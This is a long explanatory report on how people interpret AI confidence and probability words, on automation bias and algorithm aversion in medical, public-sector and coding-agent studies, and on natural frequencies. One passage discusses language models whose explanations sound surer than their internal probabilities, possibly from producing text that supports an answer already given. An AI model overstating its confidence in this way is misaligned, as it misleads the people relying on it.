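More detailed scores aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied whether people saw the AI's uncertainty for individual words or for the whole answer. Word-by-word scores made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them find its errors. A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

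### Confidence that people infer from an answer

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so users judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those judgments with the models' internal probabilities. In the study, 301 people in the US each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions.

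In the first part, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 participants saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then used only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to estimate how people would respond to a model whose wording always matched.

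| | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** (0.5 is chance) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

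People given ordinary explanations could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, though the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

Matched wording recovered much of the lost information. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same ratings. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.20 and discrimination 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

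Participants also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a single sentence giving only the answer and the model's confidence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. A caseworker who reads a full page of reasoning may therefore feel surer than one who reads a line, with no better idea of whether the answer is right.

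Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has written an answer, it may then produce whatever text best supports it. The experiments tested neither explanation.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't improve their final answers, for much the same reason as in the income experiment. It helped people recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. A caseworker who can open the file or phone the claimant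 could do more with the same warning.

### What "likely" means

Words such as "likely" and "possible" also convey a rough probability, but people and language models may interpret them differently. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal tested 17 such phrases in dozens of scenarios. According to Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026), the models' numbers differed significantly from people's for 13 of the phrases. People took "likely" to mean about a two-thirds chance, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. People and models agreed more closely on extreme phrases such as "almost certain".

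Readers can trust a statement too little or too much, depending on whether a model or a person chose the word "likely". *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% probability when the reader assumes 65%. That reader would trust the statement too little. If a doctor writes "likely" to mean 65% and a model turns it into a percentage for a patient leaflet, the patient may read 80% and trust it too much.

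The models in that study included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are also old. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on 11 expressions of likelihood. They compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers were usually close to the human averages, though somewhat higher. This is more reassuring, but Petridis and colleagues tested the expressions without a scenario. They also cite earlier research in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when they judged the statement to be true, a bias that was much larger in models than in people.

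The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others about even odds, so a model that matched the human average would still mislead many readers.

Kejriwal suggests in Ballon's article that systems could give numerical ranges alongside such words. A range would tell readers what probability "likely" stands for, but not how often claims described that way turn out to be true. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimates a probability for each phrase from how often a model's answers are correct when it uses that phrase. An office could make its own rough estimate by collecting a few hundred past answers that contain "likely" and counting how many were right.

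## How a misread number becomes a wrong decision

Only about 15% of the benefit tool's flags are right. A caseworker who believes that 95% are right may stop a claimant's payment with little thought. Another caseworker may know the true figure and stop the payment anyway, because the long queue leaves no time to open the file. Both decisions are wrong, but a clearer number would have helped only the first caseworker.

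Researchers usually call both decisions automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as treating one of the tool's 495 false alarms as fraud. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as paying one of the 10 fraudulent claims the tool fails to flag.

Overestimating how often flags are right can lead to commission errors, and overestimating how safe unflagged cases are can lead to omission errors. At a base rate of 1%, about 1 in 940 of the claims that the tool passes is fraudulent, so an office can reasonably leave those claims alone. If 40% of claims were fraudulent, about 1 in 15 of the claims that the same tool passes would be fraudulent (400 of 6,100). A caseworker who moved from the first office to one with the higher rate and still left passed claims alone would miss many frauds.

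The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In a 1999 experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students working without one. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though accurate gauges contradicted them. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of the research that followed, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that both errors depend heavily on attention and that both experts and novices make them.

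### Misreading a number or not checking

Experimenters can't tell from a wrong decision alone whether the reviewer misread a number or didn't check. To find out, they have to vary or measure something else.

Researchers can test how a stated accuracy figure affects people's decisions by changing only that figure. Yin and colleagues did this and found that the figure had only a modest effect on how often people switched to the model's answer.

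Researchers can also record what reviewers do before they decide, such as how long they take and which documents they open. If reviewers look as carefully as before and still follow wrong advice, a lack of checking can't be the whole explanation. If researchers also ask for a probability estimate with and without the AI's advice, they can calculate how much weight reviewers put on the advice.

Some studies ask people why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, then reassessed them after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence,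 the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

Many studies record only whether the final answer matches the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed trainees a numerical risk estimate beside a sentence interpreting it, and counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched a wrong interpretation. That count can't show whether the trainee misread the number, followed the sentence without looking at the number, or would have made the same mistake without the AI.

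### Wrong suggestions about medical scans

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes in detail the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

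| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The table has no column for the same radiologists working alone, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway.

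The radiologists also had good reason to trust the system, because it got the first 10 mammograms right. A tool that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the last 40, would do that only about 3% of the time, so anyone who judged it by its early record would have expected better than 70%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish radiologists who reasonably trusted a misleading record from those who stopped looking at the images.

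A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The false alarms clearly changed the inexperienced readers' judgments, though each experience level included only a few people.

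### Advice to public officials

Automation bias can also mean following a machine more readily than one would follow a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands by giving people equivalent predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert and comparing how often people followed each.

In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. In the second, they were also more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who also followed the algorithm no more than the expert but didn't favour stereotypical advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.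 The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm.

These results don't contradict the mammography experiment, because they compare how often officials accept wrong predictions from algorithms and from experts. An official who accepted every wrong prediction from both would show no automation bias by this measure, but the claimants would suffer just as much.

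### Good advice that people don't use

Overseers can also give AI too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and its opposite, which it calls algorithmic aversion. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities in chest X-rays. They worked with and without an AI's probability estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

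The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not become more accurate on average. The AI helped them when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and harmed them when its estimate was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been highly confident that there was no abnormality.

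Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model uses odds, like the calculation for the benefit tool:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = 0.26 \times \log(\text{AI's evidence}) + 0.87 \times \log(\text{own odds}) + \text{constant}$$

The "AI's evidence" is the factor by which its estimate, taken alone, should multiply the odds. If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 9. With both weights at 1, the odds become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the constant, the probability rises only to about 35%.

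Giving good advice too little weight can't by itself explain why the AI made some readings worse. The paper proves that someone whose only mistake is to underweight the AI will never do worse with it than without it, because their estimate still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

The harm came from counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the AI's estimate partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose a faint shadow makes the radiologist think disease is fairly likely, and the AI's estimate is 30%. That seems to support the radiologist's suspicion because it is higher than the AI's estimate for most patients. But if the AI usually gives a much higher estimate when such a shadow really is disease, 30% is a reason to be less suspicious. The researchers calculate that in 21.5% of assessments, treating the AI's estimate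 as independent evidence would push the radiologist in the wrong direction.

This looks like a mistake in interpreting the number, because the radiologists kept checking and took about 4% longer with the AI than without it. Before they began, they had seen figures on its performance and 50 worked examples, and only 16% said afterwards they thought it was inaccurate. They seem to have accepted that the AI was good without knowing how to combine its estimate with their own.

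People in a fact-checking experiment made less effort and still underused the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and paid them 35 cents for each correct answer. Each statement appeared beside an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The estimates were calibrated, and participants answered questions to show that they understood this.

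Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI, but participants and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, and so gave no help, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had accepted the answer the AI rated more likely.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. Checking less is a sensible way to save effort for someone who then accepts the AI's answer, but participants sometimes checked less and still overruled the AI.

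The main reason was that participants were overconfident in their own judgment. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they were certain were false and 16% of those they were certain were true. The researchers estimate that participants responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have, but gave too much weight to their own findings or beliefs. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence much too little weight.

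The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of work between people and AI was barely more accurate than the AI alone. Untrained fact-checkers who override a current model on this task will therefore usually make the result worse.

### How both can be true

One person can show both over-reliance and under-reliance with the same tool, because researchers measure over-reliance on cases where the tool is wrong and under-reliance on cases where it is right. Suppose a caseworker and a tool disagree on 100 claims, and the tool is right on 80 of them. The caseworker can't tell which 80, so they accept the tool's answer about half the time. They follow about 10 of its 20 wrong answers and reject about 40 of its 80 right ones.

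Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 claims, and a caseworker accepts half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. An experimenter who looks only at the 20 wrong answers will accurately report that the caseworker accepted 10 of them, which sounds like automation bias, while one who looks only at the 80 right answers will accurately report that the caseworker rejected 40, which sounds like aversion. The caseworker ends up right on 50 of the 100 claims and would have been right on 80 by always following the tool.

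Telling this caseworker to trust the tool less would lead them to accept fewer of its wrong answers but also to reject more of its right ones. It would help more to tell them that the tool is right in 80% of disagreements, or to give them a way to recognise the other 20%.

The experiments also differ in ways that affect which error stands out. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw a definite category from a system with a perfect record so far. Those in the X-ray experiment saw probabilities, many of them far from certain, and already had their own estimates. Adopting a system's category is easier than working out what a 30% probability adds to one's own estimate.

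### How much expertise protects people

Experts should be better at recognising wrong advice, and some evidence suggests that they are. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Each lay person had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them.

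Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The effect depended on whether the AI was right and on what appeared with its prediction.

| Shown with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
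| A written explanation by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, which suggests they made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it. In every row, a wrong prediction did more harm than a right one did good. If those effects stayed the same, an AI would have to be right on more than about 61% to 63% of images to help lay people.

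The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people may use the AI's explanation to form their initial opinion.

That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease shown in a photograph, with dozens of possibilities. Without the AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks aren't comparable. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

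Some of the difference in deference between students and physicians may just be a difference in knowledge. The researchers classed people as "deferential" if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. That includes people who would have missed those cases anyway, and students are more likely than physicians to miss them.

Other studies found that doctors were more easily misled by AI errors. In a survey of 33 physicians, half trusted false AI diagnoses (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*). In Dratsch's experiment, even very experienced radiologists got most ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

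In one nursing study, the AI's advice was itself a number. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested an early-warning tool for intensive care. According to the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. In some versions, they saw the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.

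The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that participants were equally concerned about emergencies and other patients, and a fall of 120% means that they were more concerned about the patients who weren't emergencies.

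Participants had handled many of these cases easily without AI, so the misleading percentages replaced good judgments. According to AI Frontiers, participants didn't reliably notice when the AI's predictions were wrong. The researchers' analyses suggest that they were neither making less effort nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Notes highlighting relevant data in the patient's vital signs didn't significantly change the effect of the percentages.

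The experiment included only a dozen qualified nurses, too few to show whether they resist wrong predictions better than students. The researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. That conflicts with the results for mammograms and brain scans, where experience clearly mattered. One possible reason is that radiologists were tested on the task they practice at work, while nurses may spend years on a ward without much practice at judging patients from a chart.

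### Checking the work of a coding agent

Overseers increasingly review finished work from AI agents, systems that carry out a whole task by themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who could write at least basic Python code. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

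Participants had to pass a set of checks before handing in their work. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement, so a pass was a performance figure with a stated limit. Participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

Most of them did more than run the required checks. The researchers traced how far each review got.

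| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did a general check, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

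Checking the agent's code only helped if people thought of what might be wrong. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, even though cancellations were part of the task. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

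Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence in the first half of the study averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Time was a better indicator of success, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went into fixing it.

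Skill in the task itself mattered again. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience in delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of defects they resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were better at recognising the defect when they checked, but they didn't check more often, since about 91% went beyond the required checks in both halves. Their confidence hardly changed.

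A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time, so the overall rate of 28 in 71 is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

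### How much better reading of numbers could prevent

None of these experiments measured how many wrong decisions people would have avoided by reading the numbers correctly, but two of them allow a rough estimate. The lay people in the skin study were right 75.8% of the time with help from an AI that was right on 83.3% of their images. Anyone who knew the AI's accuracy, and knew that they were right about 70% of the time alone, should have followed the AI every time. This would have removed about 30% of the errors people made with the AI's help, but they would also have accepted all of the AI's mistakes, including the melanomas it classified as harmless.

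In the fact-checking experiment, at least 7.7% of wrong answers came from participants badly combining the AI's estimate with other information. Participants already understood the AI's number, so explaining it again would have helped little. They needed to know how often they themselves were wrong, which organisations seldom measure.

Reading the figure correctly should prevent far more harm where most flags are false and the reviewer can find out the truth. A caseworker who thinks 95% of flags are right has little reason to check the flagged files. If the caseworker knows the figure is 15%, there is a strong reason to check, and most of the 495 honest claimants can be cleared if their files contain the answer. Correct reading should help less in the programmers' case, because they had already read that a pass proved little, and in most of the tasks where they missed the defect, they had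 never run a test that could reveal it.

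## How natural frequencies work and how much they help

A vendor may report only the benefit tool's sensitivity and false positive rate. Even among people who also know how common fraud is, few can work out that about 15% of the tool's flags are right. More people succeed when they see the same facts expressed as natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of cases that is split step by step.

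| | In percentages | In natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| How common fraud is | 1% of claims are fraudulent | Of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent |
| Frauds flagged | The tool flags 90% of fraudulent claims | The tool flags 90 of those 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | The tool flags 5% of honest claims | The tool also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims |

In both versions, the reader has to work out what share of flagged claims are fraudulent. With percentages, this takes five steps, most of them with decimals: subtract 1% from 100% to get the share of honest claims, multiply 1% by 90%, multiply 99% by 5%, add the results (0.9% and 4.95%), and divide 0.9% by the total. With natural frequencies, it takes two steps, adding 90 and 495 and then dividing 90 by 585. If the text also gives the total of 585, only the division is left.

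The person who writes "495 of the 9,900" has already done the multiplication, so the reader doesn't have to.

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) illustrates natural frequencies with an imagined doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her career, and 10 of them had a disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the 990 others. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to see that the chance of disease is 8 in 103, or about 8%. She doesn't have to account separately for the disease affecting 1 person in 100, because the 95 already reflects how many people are healthy.

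### Counts that leave out the base rate

Counts don't work this way if they leave out the base rate. Suppose a brochure says that the tool flags "90 out of 100 fraudulent claims and only 5 out of 100 honest claims". A reader who adds and divides as before gets 90 out of 95, or about 95%, when the right answer is 15%. The brochure uses groups of the same size, but an office with 100 fraudulent claims has 9,900 honest ones.

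In *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004) give an example from a screening test for bowel cancer. They write the base rate as 30 out of 10,000, the sensitivity as 5,000 out of 10,000 and the false positive rate as 300 out of 10,000. Each count refers to a different group of 10,000 people. Someone who combined the last two counts as if they came from the same group would conclude that 94% of people who test positive have cancer, when the true figure is about 5%.

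A reader can check whether figures are natural frequencies by seeing whether the groups add up to the original total. In the benefit example, the 100 fraudulent and 9,900 honest claims add up to the original 10,000. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, warn that "1 of 10" is a natural frequency only when it is part of a larger count.

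A vendor that tests its tool on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims will get counts like the brochure's without rewriting anything.

Writing percentages as shares of a group doesn't help either. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had 15 students solve problems worded as chances ("the probability is 80% that she will test positive") or as shares ("80% of women with breast cancer will test positive"). The students used a correct method in 66 of 540 answers with chances and 60 of 540 with shares. Mike and Hazzan's rewritten problem about tomato bushes had the same defect as the brochure, because its "5 out of 100" wasn't part of a larger count. That may be why the rewritten problem helped machine-learning students so little.

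### Tests on students, doctors and lawyers

In their main experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, including one on breast cancer screening. None of the students knew Bayes' rule. Each student attempted every problem twice, in different versions a week apart, and wrote down their working. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as right only if it was correct to within rounding and the working showed a valid method.

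The students got 16% of answers right with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Shorter versions of the problems gave only how many people tested positive and how many both tested positive and had the disease. On these, the students got 28% right with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer then tested 48 German doctors, who had practised for 14 years on average. Each solved four problems about medical tests, two with percentages and two with natural frequencies. In the bowel cancer problem, 0.3% of people have the disease, the test detects half of them, and 3% of healthy people also test positive. In natural frequencies, 30 of 10,000 people have cancer and 15 of them test positive, along with 300 of the 9,970 others. The chance that someone who tests positive has cancer is therefore about 5%. One of the 24 doctors who saw percentages found this answer,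 compared with 16 of the 24 who saw natural frequencies.

Quoting only this problem makes the effect look larger than it was. Over all four problems, the doctors were right 10% of the time with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. On a problem about a rare metabolic disorder, the share of correct answers only doubled. Still, the improvement is large for people without training, and they also worked faster with natural frequencies. One clinic director added the sensitivity to the false positive rate in the breast cancer problem, got 90%, and called it nonsense. He said "But that's so easy" when he reached the bowel cancer problem, which was in natural frequencies.

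The format also changed the mistakes doctors made. With percentages, they often gave the sensitivity as their answer or subtracted the false positive rate from it. For the benefit tool, these methods would give 90% and 85%. With natural frequencies, the common mistakes were to give the base rate or the share of people who test positive, which would be 1% and about 6% for the benefit tool. The answers from the doctors' wrong methods were off by an average of 51 percentage points with percentages and 29 with natural frequencies. A caseworker who made one of the natural-frequency mistakes would be closer to the right answer, but might dismiss flags that deserve a look.

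Other professionals improved too. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report that law students and jurists who judged DNA evidence were right 3% of the time with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. They were also more likely to convict when they saw probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers' share of right answers rose from 19.7% with probabilities to 38.8% with natural frequencies. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial on a collection of such studies, inexperienced business students gained more than experienced managers.

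The average over many experiments is lower. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles estimated about 4% correct answers with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies make a right answer about six times as likely, but about three quarters of people still get it wrong.

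Fenwick and colleagues say that accuracy with natural frequencies is usually between 20% and 50%, depending on the task. The Salzburg students were near the top of that range, perhaps partly because they worked carefully. They spent an average of 73 minutes on the first 15 problems, or about five minutes on each. A caseworker with a long queue is unlikely to spend that long working out what a flag means.

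### Ready-made counts or training

Approvers often have only percentages from a vendor, so they may need to work out the counts themselves. Doctors can learn to do this quickly. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) reports on 160 gynaecologists who were asked how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Only 21% answered correctly from percentages. After one session on turning percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did.

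The gynaecologists improved after a training class, but people sometimes cite this result as if they had only seen the numbers in another format. Hoffrage and colleagues give the 21% and 87% as results for probabilities and natural frequencies without mentioning the training. An official who read their summary might expect a redesigned data sheet to produce the same improvement without a class.

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. In the study, 577 final-year medical students attempted one problem in percentages and another in natural frequencies, spent an hour being taught how to translate percentages into counts, and then attempted the same two problems again.

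| | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in percentages | 36% | 64% |
| Problem in natural frequencies | 68% | 89% |

Seeing natural frequencies without training (68%) worked about as well as learning to translate probabilities into them (64%), and having both worked best. Feufel and colleagues therefore want test manuals to give natural frequencies and medical schools to teach students how to translate probabilities into them.

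The study had no untrained control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice. The two formats were also tested on different problems. In the natural-frequency problem, 500 of a town's 1,000 people sing in a choir. Of those 500, 100 are men, as are 300 of the other 500. Students had to find the chance that a randomly chosen man is in the choir, which is 100 out of 400. Because the two groups are the same size, someone who ignored the base rate would still get the right answer. The 68% is therefore weak evidence of how people would do with a tool that looks for something rare.

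People seem to retain training in natural frequencies longer than training in Bayes' rule. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe an experiment in which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some students to draw up frequency counts and others to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. Five weeks later, the typical student taught frequency counts solved 90% of problems, compared with 15% for the typical student taught Bayes' rule. Fenwick and colleagues describe a classroom study of medical students in which 47% of those trained in natural frequencies gave correct solutions two months later, compared with 16% of those taught Bayes' rule.

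But people can retain the formula if they have a reason to. According to Fenwick and colleagues, formula-trained students who could earn a bonus stayed at around 70%, and some said they had practised. In a South Korean study, medical students who already knew the formula often did at least as well with further training in it as with natural frequencies, while those who didn't know it gained more from natural frequencies. Having only heard of Bayes' rule helps little. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that German medical students who had heard of it solved 49% of problems, compared with 47% for those who hadn't.

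Hoffrage and colleagues found that the skill also carries over to harder problems. They taught medical students to use natural frequencies for one disease and a test with two results. The students then solved 40% of problems with a three-result test and 81% of problems with two tests. This matters because many AI tools give more than a yes or no. A fraud tool might label each claim low, medium or high risk, and an approver would want to know how many claims at each level are fraudulent.

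An office that has checked its past flags can tell caseworkers that about 15 of every 100 are right, so nobody needs to calculate anything. Nearly all these experiments tested whether people could work out such a figure, which is harder than reading it. Natural frequencies are more useful to an approver who has a vendor's rates and the office's own base rate, or to a caseworker who can't believe that a tool with 90% sensitivity is usually wrong when it flags a claim.

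### Why counts help

Psychologists have argued for more than two decades about why natural frequencies work. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that natural frequencies shorten the calculation and that the mind evolved to work with counts. People and animals, they say, have always learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, whereas percentages came into common use only in the 19th century. Other researchers go further and propose that people have an evolved mental mechanism that both takes in and produces frequencies.

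Supporters of the rival "nested sets" account think natural frequencies help because readers can see how the groups fit inside one another, with the 90 flagged frauds inside the 100 frauds and the 100 frauds inside the 10,000 claims. They think any other presentation that made this equally clear, even one without counts, should help as much.

Shorter calculations explain only part of the benefit of natural frequencies. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* found that accuracy falls as the number of steps rises. But in the Salzburg experiment, students did better with the full version in natural frequencies, which needed an addition and a division, than with the short version in percentages, which needed only a division (46% against 28%). Medical students showed a smaller gap on the same comparison (57% against 50%), so people who are comfortable with percentages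 may benefit mostly from the saved steps.

Several findings support the nested-sets explanation. Fenwick and colleagues describe experiments by Girotto and Gonzalez in which people who weren't given natural frequencies did better when the question asked for the two numbers in the final fraction. This also points to a problem with the original experiment, because students who saw natural frequencies had to fill in "___ out of ___", which hints at what to look for, while those who saw percentages had to give a probability. In another experiment, students learned from diagrams worded in terms of either frequencies or chances. Both groups improved greatly, and the data favoured "no difference" between them by about five to one.

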